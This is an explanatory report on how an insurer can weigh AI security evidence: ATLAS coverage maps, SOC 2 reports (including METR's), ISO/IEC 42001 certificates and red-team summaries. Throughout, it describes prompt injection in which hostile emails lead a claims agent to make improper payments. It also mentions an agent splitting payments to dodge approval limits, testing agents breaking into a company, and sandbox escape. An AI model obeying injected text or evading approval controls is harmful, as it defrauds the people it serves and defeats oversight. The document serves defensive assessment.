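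Automating the labels doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used several language models to judge which techniques appear in recorded network attacks. It excluded 12 techniques, 17.6% of its starting list, because it couldn't resolve the models' disagreements about them.

MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might be a good thing. This is reasonable if the labels are meant to help an analyst understand an alert, but it doesn't help buyers, who compare coverage percentages. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

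Rules can also lose much of their value after being tagged. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to Sigma, the public collection of detection rules that had the highest coverage in the earlier comparison, at 79%. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's path just by choosing the right filename.

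Exclusions don't change a coverage figure, because the rule is still tagged with its technique. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one for its technique, which was true of 84 of the 329 techniques in the collection. Dhananjeyan and U studied the text of shared rules rather than any company's defences, so they can't say how many intrusions the exclusions let through. But they cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a live company network.

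The insurer's supplier could easily do the same. If its filter for prompt injection kept blocking honest claims from a large broker, someone might exempt the broker's address. The map would not change, but a fraudster who got into the broker's mailbox would bypass the filter.

These studies concern ordinary intrusions. Maps onto ATLAS may be better or worse, but there is some reason to expect them to be worse. Anyone can read a Sigma rule and work out exactly what will trigger it, but a filter for prompt injection is often a model, and its owner can find out what it misses only by testing it.

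### How much the AI catalogues leave out

Covering every threat in a catalogue means less if the catalogue has large gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 AI security frameworks, including ATLAS, against a list of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%.

Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. That can't be true if 65.3% is the share of all threats that OWASP covers, because the overall share can't be higher than the share in every category. Both statements could be true if the percentage is an average score divided by the top mark on a scale from 1 to 3. In that case OWASP averaged about 1.96, a little under halfway up the scale, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

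The list is also uncertain. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified professional did the initial review. The study is decent evidence that existing frameworks have gaps in this area, but its percentages depend on the list as much as the supplier's 91% depends on the ATLAS release.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) looked for threats missing from ATLAS in research papers, software repositories and the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. It lists eight cases from that database and labels six of them "traditional" attacks rather than adversarial attacks on a model. An AI system can therefore suffer a publicly recorded attack that mapping threats to ATLAS would miss.

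### Threats that have no row

Threat catalogues omit some threats because nobody has reported them. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception about ATT&CK is that it describes every attack, when it includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and MITRE has since added many entries on agents, but the criticism still applies to new kinds of attack.

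A buyer can often think of such a threat before anyone reports it. One item on Nguyen and colleagues' list concerns systems that carry out an action if nobody answers a request for approval in time. An attacker could submit a large payment on a Friday with a two-hour approval limit, and it would go through before anyone came back on Monday. Even without a case study, the insurer can ask what its agent does when an approval request expires.

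Catalogues also omit some threats because they tend to assume a human adversary who starts on the outside. A supplier's employee who can change the agent's permissions does not need to break in. MITRE's centre keeps a separate knowledge base for insiders, so a supplier could complete its ATLAS map without consulting the one for insiders.

The AI system can itself be the threat, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The catalogues are starting to address attackers' use of AI. In October 2026, MITRE added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK. But an agent that splits a payment to avoid an approval limit is neither a hacker nor a hacker's tool. It already has the access it needs, and screening incoming emails will not detect it. Non-determinism, which includes agents'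 plans diverging unpredictably, had the lowest average score of any category in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

### What a coverage map is good for

A map is useful for finding gaps and planning tests, and both depend on the individual rows rather than the total. Each empty row should lead to a decision that the technique doesn't apply to this system, that the supplier accepts the risk, or that someone needs to build a control. The controls listed in full rows need testing, starting with those for the techniques to which the system is most exposed. The committee should also add rows for insiders, the agent's own misbehaviour and any threats specific to the product.

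A good row for the insurer's agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection, ATLAS release 2026.05 |
| Control | Software outside the model checks the payee and amount of every payment |
| Installed | In the version the insurer will use; no exemptions |
| Last test | September 2026, by an outside firm: 300 emails, six variants |
| Result | The agent attempted two improper payments; the control blocked both |
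| Not tested | Instructions hidden in photographs; testers who knew how the control worked |

This row adds no more to the percentage than one that contains only a product's name. But the committee can learn from it that the model can be fooled, that the payment check has worked so far, and which two tests to ask for next.

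## What a SOC 2 report says and leaves out

The second document in the insurer's file is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) Type 2 report. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, sets the rules for these reports, and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may issue one. The AICPA told California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, that a CPA who does this work must be independent in both fact and appearance. But some examinations are less careful than others, and accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* worry about boilerplate reports.

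### Management draws the boundary and picks the controls

A SOC 2 examination can cover five categories. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, counts 61 criteria in the current set:

| Category | Criteria | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 33 | Unauthorised access to systems and information |
| Availability | 3 | Whether the system is up when customers need it |
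| Processing integrity | 5 | Whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised |
| Confidentiality | 2 | Protection and disposal of confidential information |
| Privacy | 18 | Handling of personal information |

Security is compulsory, and the supplier adds other categories to match what it has promised its customers. Processing integrity is among the rarest because it generally matters only to companies that process transactions, such as claims processors, according to the audit firm Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024). The insurer's agent processes claims, so a report on Security alone would omit the category closest to the insurer's main worry.

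The supplier's managers choose the categories, describe the system, decide where its boundary lies, identify the risks and write the controls. The accountant then judges their work against two sets of criteria, one for the description of the system and one for the design and operation of the controls. Blanco-Best (2022) lists both sets in a written statement to the US Department of Labor.

The criteria for controls describe outcomes and leave the means to the supplier. Many end with "to meet the entity's objectives", and the supplier sets those objectives too. The AICPA attaches "points of focus" to each criterion, which an accountant may look for in the supplier's controls. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the controls need not address every one. Two suppliers with quite different controls can therefore both get clean reports.

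### Design on one day, operation over a period

Suppose the supplier requires a second person to review every change to the agent's permissions. In a Type 1 examination, the accountant assesses whether this control is in place on a single date and would work if people followed it. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant also tests whether people followed it over a period of months.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report can cover a short period. Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024), a public example from a software company, covers 9 September to 9 December 2024. The AICPA lets a company display its SOC logo for twelve months after the date of the report, so three months of tested operation can be enough to display the logo for a year.

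Accountants seldom check every instance of a control. If the supplier made 400 changes during the period, the accountant might pick 25 and look for evidence that each was reviewed. If 20 of the 400 had no review, a random sample of 25 would miss all 20 about 27% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect but much weaker evidence against occasional skipped reviews, even one of which may be enough for an attacker.

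When a test shows that a control did not operate as described, the accountant records an *exception*. The accountant may still give a clean ("unqualified") opinion if, for example, only 1 of the 25 changes lacked a review and other controls meet the same criterion. If the failure is serious enough, the accountant gives a *qualified opinion*, which holds except for the problem it describes. The committee should read the test results even when the opinion is clean, because the report can still contain an exception about who can change the payment tool, which matters far more to the insurer than one about late staff appraisals.

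### Controls that belong to somebody else

Most suppliers rent part of their systems from other companies, which accountants call subservice organisations. A supplier's managers can include a subservice organisation's controls in the examination or *carve them out*. After a carve-out, the accountant assumes, without checking, that the subservice organisation has certain controls.

The customer is responsible for other controls. The supplier might assume that the insurer closes the accounts of staff who leave and caps payments. If the insurer does neither, it can't count on the protection that the accountant's opinion describes.

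Carve-outs matter here because the insurer's supplier licenses its language model. If the supplier carves out the model's developer, the accountant will have examined the rest of the system but not the model, which is the component a fraudster's email is meant to fool.

### METR's report, part by part

Suppliers usually show SOC 2 reports only to people who agree to keep them confidential, but METR has published one. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, sometimes before their developers release them, and it had about 30 staff at the time of the report. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* covers the platform it uses to run these evaluations, as it stood on 1 August 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed the report on 16 December 2025.

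| Section | Author | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insight Assurance | 2–4 | The opinion, its scope and its limits |
| 2 | METR | 6 | Management's assertion about the description and the controls |
| 3 | METR | 8–20 | The description of the system |
| 4 | METR | 22–40 | METR's controls, under the AICPA's criteria |

The auditor's own text thus takes up three of the 40 pages.

METR chose only the Security category for its SOC 2 report. The report covers the production platform, which consists of the interfaces for submitting evaluations, the machines that run them, the stored data, the proxy that connects the platform to AI models, and the viewer for results. It excludes non-production accounts and developer sandboxes, where engineers try things out.

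An incident in March 2026 shows why such a boundary matters. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key for public AI models from a researcher's personal server, after a flaw in an app on the server silently disabled the app's login check. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The server was apparently outside METR's boundary, so the theft doesn't contradict the auditor's opinion, but it would have surprised a customer who assumed the SOC 2 report covered the whole organisation.

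METR runs the platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and excludes AWS's controls from the audit. METR assumes that AWS physically secures its data centres and destroys old hardware, but Insight Assurance evaluated neither control. METR says it reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report each year, which is the usual remedy.

METR also writes that AWS is responsible for designing and configuring the architecture of METR's system within AWS. Cloud customers normally do that themselves, and it isn't one of the two assumed controls, so it's unclear who actually does it. METR's list of software includes OpenAI as an "AI tool", next to Slack, with no assumed controls. METR states that its commitments don't depend on any controls on its users' side.

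Insight Assurance concludes that METR's description meets the criteria and that METR's controls were suitably designed. The design is suitable if it would give reasonable assurance that METR keeps its security commitments, provided that the controls operated effectively on the date the report covers and that AWS applied the controls METR assumed. Insight Assurance gives no opinion on whether either condition held, which is normal for a Type 1 report.

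METR also wrote the six commitments that the auditor judged the plan against. They cover access, intrusion detection, scans and penetration tests, incident handling, encryption, and data retention and disposal, but not what an AI model does.

In its SOC 2 report on METR, Insight Assurance warns that people make mistakes and bypass controls, and that its conclusions about the design of the controls may not hold in future if conditions change or compliance declines. It also says the system description is written for the common needs of many readers and may omit details that matter to a particular reader. The one change METR reports after the examination date is the move of its main internal service from Vivaria to Inspect Action.

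### What the control tables contain

Section 4 has 144 numbered entries under the 33 Security criteria, but only about 65 different controls, because many are repeated. The control on vulnerability scans, for example, appears under eight criteria. One criterion, on physical access, has no METR control because METR leaves it to AWS.

The controls include background checks, security training, quarterly reviews of who has access, encryption, firewalls, patching, approval of software changes, tests of the incident response plan and cyber insurance. A buyer should worry about a company that lacks them.

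No control in the tables concerns a model's behaviour or mentions prompt injection. None limits what an AI agent may do, screens the text it reads or checks its output. METR says in Section 3 that its evaluations run in secure sandboxes, but Section 4 has no control specifically for a model that tries to break out of one. General controls such as firewalls and a segmented network would help by limiting where an escaped agent can go, but they would do little for a company whose agent already has permission to make payments.

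Section 4 also has no control for penetration tests, although METR lists them among its commitments in Section 3, so readers can't tell from the control tables whether anyone tests the platform by attacking it. METR may well carry out these tests. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) mentions security testing at least once a year. (The same post incorrectly calls the SOC 2 report a "certification".)

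Some entries are also vague. According to one, METR tracks critical and high vulnerabilities "to remediation", with no deadline given. EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* warns that very similar phrases may no longer suffice, now that AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities. In the description in Section 3, METR promises critical patches within three days and others within seven, but someone who reads only the control tables will miss these deadlines.

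### What the criteria ask of an AI supplier

Blaming METR alone for these gaps would be unfair, because the AICPA's current criteria, which date from 2017, include no special requirements for AI companies. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022).

Some audit firms think that the criteria are general enough to take in AI risks anyway. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* treats them as principles that can guide a company in adding AI to its controls, and AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) presents SOC 2 as a framework for documenting how a company governs and controls its AI systems. Schellman goes into more detail:

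- The access criteria can cover who may use a model.
- The monitoring criteria can cover misuse of the AI system.
- The criterion on change management can cover how the company develops it.
- The criterion on vendors can cover companies that supply AI.
- Processing integrity can cover wrong outputs, whether from a model's inventions or from poisoned data.

Schellman also names subjects that SOC 2 doesn't necessarily cover, including bias, responsible use and safety.

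Prompt injection also fits the current criteria. Criterion CC6.6 covers access measures against threats from outside the system's boundary, such as a fraudster's email. METR lists seven controls under this criterion: encrypted remote access, intrusion detection, encrypted transmission, firewalls, yearly review of the firewall rules, hardening standards and patching. The insurer's supplier could list the same seven, and the email would still get past them all because the agent is supposed to receive email.

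When a criterion is broad enough to include prompt injection, a supplier can meet it without considering that attack. Whether the audit covers prompt injection depends on which risks management identifies and what the accountant asks about.

Auditors therefore have to improvise to some extent. KPMG advertises a course by saying that auditors and the companies they examine need to understand when AI is relevant to a SOC examination. The AICPA drafted new criteria in 2026 that do mention AI, but Fitzgerald expects audit firms will still have to agree on a uniform method for judging AI controls. Until they do, if two competent accountants examine the same claims agent, one might test the software that checks payments and the other might not.

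The website State of AI quotes the audit firm Linford & Co as saying that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its output.

The criteria permit a good examination of an AI agent, but they don't require one.

### What the AICPA proposed in 2026

In October 2026 the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria with new points of focus on AI, as Umesh reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). The new points cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated output, training data and automated decisions.

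The draft cuts the criteria from 61 to 50, and those for Security from 33 to 20. It adds no criterion specifically for AI, but Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI language in 17 of the 50, including 12 of the 20 for Security. Prompt injection comes under an access criterion, CC5.6. The vendor criterion, CC8.1, gets a point of focus on evaluating third-party components, including AI models and the interfaces software uses to call them. That would give an accountant a clear reason to ask the insurer's supplier about the model it licenses.

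An accountant who works from the new list will find it harder to overlook prompt injection. A supplier could still leave it out, since each point of focus remains optional and the AICPA is still developing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI components.

The AICPA is taking comments on the new criteria until 15 January 2027. They would apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, although suppliers could adopt them early. Fitzgerald expects that auditors will mostly use the current 2017 criteria for Type 2 periods that start in 2027, so the insurer may keep receiving reports under those criteria well into 2028. The AICPA is also revising the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

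### Adding AI controls in a "SOC 2+" report

A supplier that doesn't want to wait can ask for a SOC 2+ report, in which the accountant tests controls against a second framework as well as the usual criteria. Schellman explains that the extra material goes into Section 4 and that the accountant tests the design of the controls in a Type 1 report or their operation in a Type 2. The second framework can be the 38 controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the certificate in the insurer's file. These controls cover areas such as AI impact assessments, data for AI systems and responsible use. Schellman sells both SOC 2 examinations and ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and it recommends the certification as the more complete option for companies that can afford it.

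In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 and is aimed at AI agents, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The partners advertise it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA would have little reason to add a second standard if it thought SOC 2 was enough for agents.

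The value of a SOC 2+ report depends on what the supplier adds to the standard SOC 2 criteria. A supplier could assess the impact of its agent, look after its training data and still sell an agent that follows instructions in hostile emails. The insurer might gain more from one extra control written for its own problem, in which software outside the model compares the payee and amount of every payment with the insurer's records and blocks any mismatch.

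An accountant could examine this control with ordinary methods, by inspecting the settings, finding out who can change them and tracing a sample of payments through the check. The accountant wouldn't need to judge how the model behaves. The examination would show that the check operated during the audit period, but not how well it would withstand someone trying to get round it.

### What a clean report entitles the insurer to believe

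Suppose the supplier's Type 2 report has a clean opinion, covers Security only, carves out the cloud host and the model's developer, and lists controls much like METR's. It bears very unevenly on the four claims that the insurer might care about:

| Claim | Support from the report |
|---|---|
| A second person reviews every change to the agent's permissions | Good, if this is a listed control. The accountant tested a sample, so a few changes may have escaped review |
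| No outsider can obtain the key to the payment system | Moderate. The accountant tested access controls inside the boundary, but may not have looked for copies of the key elsewhere, and perhaps nobody tried to steal it |
| No email can bring about a payment outside the insurer's rules | Almost none, unless a listed control checks payments |
| The model does not follow instructions hidden in text that it should only read | Almost none |

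The insurer may reasonably be more confident that the supplier manages its servers and staff procedures carefully. But the examination could hardly show whether an agent obeys one hostile email in twenty or one in a thousand, because the accountant had no reason to send the agent any.

A SOC 2 report may offer a little indirect evidence about an agent's security, because a company that is careful about access and software changes is perhaps more likely to have built its agent carefully. This is a guess about the company's habits, and the committee shouldn't substitute it for a test.

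Support for even the first two claims depends on details in the report. The committee should check the period covered, the exceptions and the duties that the supplier leaves to its customers. It should also check whether the system description places the payment tool inside the boundary. If the tool is outside, the accountant has given no opinion on the part of the system that can lose the insurer's money.

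## What a certificate covers

The third document in the insurer's file is the certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. A certificate can cover a person, a product or a management system.

If the supplier's head of security has passed the CISSP examination, for example, the certificate covers that person. Texas certifies cloud products for its state agencies, and Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026) records one such certificate for named products, including the interface through which developers use Anthropic's Claude models. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs its AI work. The supplier may manage the claims agent under this system, but nobody has certified the agent.

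### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard requires an organisation to decide which of its AI work the management system covers, make people responsible for it, assess the risks, audit itself and correct problems. The organisation must also assess how its AI could affect people and society. According to Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A are grouped under nine objectives and extend to the life cycle of AI systems and dealings with suppliers.

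An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. Tamura (2025) explains in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* that it chooses controls based on its risk and impact assessments. The organisation records its choice in a statement of applicability, where it must justify every control it leaves out. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* goes further, stating that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

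One of the controls asks the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The organisation decides which attacks to try and how many are allowed to succeed. The insurer's supplier could meet this control by testing its prompt injection filter with 50 English phrases, as long as it wrote the procedure down, followed it and kept the results. A good auditor might ask why the risk assessment doesn't mention other languages, but others might not.

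### Two stages, then yearly visits

Sigman and Tamura both work for Schellman, a firm that issues these certificates, and Tamura gives typical lengths for each step:

| Step | Length | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1–2 days | Review the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability |
| Stage 2, usually 4–12 weeks later | 3–9 days or more | Check whether people carry out the policies and controls |
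| Surveillance, once a year | About a third of the initial time | Check again, often on a sample of the controls |

The certificate lasts three years, and the organisation must have a full audit before it expires. If the auditors find a nonconformity (a requirement the organisation doesn't meet), the organisation must deal with it before it gets the certificate. A reader therefore has to check the audit report to learn whether the auditors found nothing or found a dozen problems that the organisation then fixed.

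Stage 2 covers what people do as well as what they have written down. Tamura describes the work as document review and meetings with the people responsible, and Sigman adds observation of processes. A few days of this can show whether the supplier holds its risk reviews, but it does not include sending the agent hostile emails.

The auditors may not see the source code, because a supplier can report in advance that some information, such as code or raw data, is too sensitive to show them. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the supplier grants access. The insurer can ask what the supplier held back.

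### Who certifies the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first certified against ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft of the standard was even out. National accreditation bodies guard against this by examining a certification body's methods and its auditors' competence, watching it carry out an audit, and repeating the process every year. These bodies include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and NABCB in India. An unaccredited certifier may do honest work, but no accreditation body has checked that work.

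ISO (2025) published extra rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. They add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist for certification bodies that seek accreditation, quotes both sets at length. Among the new rules are these:

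- A certification body may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not recommend specific solutions to them.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment".
- It may not outsource the certification work.
- Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training.
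- The certificate has to identify the version of the statement of applicability and make clear that it doesn't authorise anyone to label a product.

The general rules already banned certification bodies from consulting on management systems, so ISO/IEC 42006 mostly spells out what this means for AI. It allows a readiness review before the audit, but only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready. For example, the certification body can point out that the client has no procedure for testing agents, but it can't design one and then certify it.

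The requirements for auditors are sensible for an audit of management, but nobody on the team needs to have attacked an AI system. During a transition period that runs into 2027, a team leader may count audits of information security in place of the audits of AI management otherwise required, presumably because so few people have audited AI management.

Some of the best-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic (2025) followed in January 2025. Both certificates came from accredited certifiers, which means an accreditation body had checked each certifier against the general rules. A buyer should still ask whether the latest surveillance audit followed ISO/IEC 42006.

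### The older standard on information security

Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of controls (93 in the current edition), a statement of applicability and a three-year cycle. It covers information security, which Sigman sums up as access control, encryption, network security and operational security. ISO/IEC 42001 covers bias, transparency, human oversight and other matters that have little to do with attackers.

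A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard with "AI" in its name, isn't necessarily better evidence of an AI system's security than one for ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27001 is more relevant if the insurer worries that an outsider might obtain the key to the payment system. ISO/IEC 42001 bears more on how the supplier decided to let the agent issue payments. Neither standard requires anyone to find out how the agent responds to a fraudster.

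A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't necessarily have one for ISO/IEC 42001. *Establishing Clear AI Governance and Accountability*, a brochure from the British certification body BSI, warns that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not automatically cover AI governance. Anthropic lists both certificates for its commercial products. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists ISO/IEC 27001 and three related standards on cloud security and privacy, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

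### Three scope statements compared

A certificate applies only within its scope, and companies word their scopes very differently. The first column below comes from A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, which sells AI agents for office work. The second comes from a footnote by ServiceNow's general counsel in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025). The third comes from OpenAI's announcement of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

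| | Automation Anywhere | ServiceNow | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Products | All AI-based automation products, including agents | ServiceNow AI, including its agents, tools and utilities | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| Sites | Headquarters in San Jose, California | None given | None given |
| Roles | AI provider, AI user | AI producer, AI provider | None given |
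| Models | Its own and other companies' | Its own and other companies' | None given |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, June 2025 | Version 1.0, August 2025 | None given |

The roles listed in a certificate's scope help show whether it covers model training. In ISO's vocabulary, a producer designs and develops AI systems, a provider offers them to customers, and a user uses them. ServiceNow's certificate includes the producer role. Automation Anywhere's doesn't, although its scope includes "custom homegrown models" and its registered activities include development and data science. It probably covers some of the company's model training, but a customer worried about poisoned training data would have to ask.

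In both cases, the training of other companies' models is outside the certificate's scope. Automation Anywhere reaches such models through cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Its auditors can examine how it chooses and oversees those services, but not how OpenAI trained a model. The same limit applies to the insurer's supplier and its licensed model. The supplier also can't claim the developer's certificate as its own. AWS, for example, tells its customers that they are "not automatically certified by association".

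A product's name in a scope statement is easy to misread. BSI lists an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for Microsoft Limited in Reading, England, whose scope begins "Azure Cloud & AI" and goes on to human resources. This looks like a list of the company's departments, so a buyer shouldn't take it for a certificate of the Azure cloud service. A company's certificates also don't necessarily cover everything it sells. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed eight products for businesses and schools. Six were in scope for all three frameworks listed, and the other two were in scope for only two. The free version of ChatGPT wasn't on the list, so none of this compliance would cover claims that an employee of the supplier pasted into it.

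None of the three statements mentions how a model behaves. A-LIGN adds that its certificate "shall in no way imply" that the organisation's products or services are certified, including those in scope. Elmer's article claims that the certification validates that ServiceNow's AI capabilities "meet rigorous standards and requirements", but its footnote correctly limits the certification to the management system.

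### The same certificate with a different model

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how different a certificate is from a finding about a model. Copilot received its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2025. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that it passed again in 2026 and that neither audit found any nonconformities. Neowin reports that between the two audits, Copilot went from using only OpenAI's models to using Anthropic's as well.

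Two models can respond quite differently to the same hostile email. The management system could still pass in both years because the auditors examined how Microsoft assesses risks, manages data and oversees its suppliers, which it could do well with either set of models. This is reasonable, since a certificate that lapsed with every change of model would seldom be valid. But it means a clean audit shows very little about how easily any of the models can be fooled.

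Some certification bodies openly state the limits of their work. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2025) for Google's information security management system says that the assessment is based on samples and disclaims "any form of assurance" about how the certified organisation performs. This is partly legal caution, because EY is an accounting group and accountants use "assurance" as a technical term. The certificate does show that EY CertifyPoint examined the system and decided that it met the standard, but it gives a committee no promise about results, which the issuer expressly declined to make.

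For the insurer, the certificate is fair evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and that the supplier reviews them regularly. It supports the claim that a second person reviews every change to the agent's permissions only if the supplier has adopted that rule as one of its controls and the auditors looked at it. The statement of applicability may show whether the supplier adopted the rule, and the audit report may show whether the auditors looked at it. The committee should ask for both documents, in the versions that belong to the certificate.

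### Schemes that ask about attacks on AI

Several newer schemes add requirements specific to the security of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes one of the most detailed, the AI Controls Matrix. Its guidance for auditors of companies that develop models, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), goes well beyond anything in a SOC 2 report. Auditors should, among other things:

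- pick a sample of models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing before release;
- check that the developer screens inputs for prompt attacks, including attacks in other languages and in media other than text;
- confirm that the developer holds regular red-team exercises and acts on the findings;
- verify that the developer tested its models again after fixing them.

An auditor who works through this list can hardly overlook prompt injection, and a filter exposed only to English phrases would fall short. But the developer arranges the tests, and the auditor checks that they took place and led to improvements. The developer also sets the criteria for accepting a new system. A model that followed one hostile prompt in 20 could pass if the developer considered that rate acceptable.

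The guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year, and they direct auditors to SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports as evidence where these exist. A good result may therefore be based partly on documents the insurer already has. The auditor is also supposed to confirm that those reports cover the places where the developer trains its models, a useful check that few buyers could make themselves.

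The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR, in which a listing can mean several things. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about itself. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) is a Level 1 entry that uses the general questionnaire for cloud services. STAR for AI, the AI version of the programme, has a Level 2 that builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft has reached that level, according to the Polish trade site CentrumXP. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) consists of an ISO/IEC 42001 entry without a scope. A supplier's statement that it is listed in STAR is therefore of little use without the level and scope.

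HITRUST, an American organisation best known for certifying the security of healthcare companies, offers an AI security assessment with up to 44 requirements on top of its ordinary ones. An approved outside firm examines and scores the supplier's controls, and HITRUST reviews that firm's work before issuing a certificate, which lasts one or two years depending on the type of assessment. A supplier that scores too low gets no certificate. The score measures how well the supplier has implemented its controls, so a supplier can score well even if no one has measured how often attacks on its agent succeed.

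AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that the AICPA has paired with SOC 2, comes closest to answering the insurer's question. It requires an audit of the supplier's controls and also requires outside testers to attack the agent itself every few months. An insurer that can choose which of these schemes its supplier joins should choose this one. It should then ask for the test results and ask what result would have made the supplier lose its certificate, because a supplier can meet a requirement to be tested and still do badly in the test.

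### What a certificate counts for in law

Sigman notes that Microsoft requires its suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An insurer could put the same requirement in its purchase contract.

Certificates count for much less in law. Under the general rules for certification, an audit of a management system "is not a legal compliance audit", and BSI acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation. A certificate also doesn't give the insurer anyone to sue if the agent pays a fraudster. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to carry insurance or an equivalent, but NABCB quotes a note stating that this is not product liability.

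Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, if a high-risk AI system conforms to a *harmonised standard*, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and this presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a certificate for it gives no presumption of conformity.

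Another reason for this is that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, while Article 15 of the Act sets them for a system. High-risk systems must withstand attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, including data poisoning and inputs crafted to mislead a model. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have therefore been writing separate standards for the Act, including prEN 18286 on quality management and prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025, and a draft gives no presumption of conformity either. A supplier that claims to conform to one of them should be able to point to its reference in the Official Journal.

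Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and the claims agent is probably not one if it only pays for damaged cars. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for people in life and health insurance, but not paying ordinary claims.

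## What a red-team or penetration test shows

The fourth document in the insurer's file is the two-page summary of a red-team test, in which testers attacked the claims agent 300 times and never succeeded. They sent the agent hostile emails, which neither the accountant nor the certification body had any reason to do. How much their failure should reassure the committee depends on how skilled they were and how hard they tried, but the summary gives only the number of attempts.

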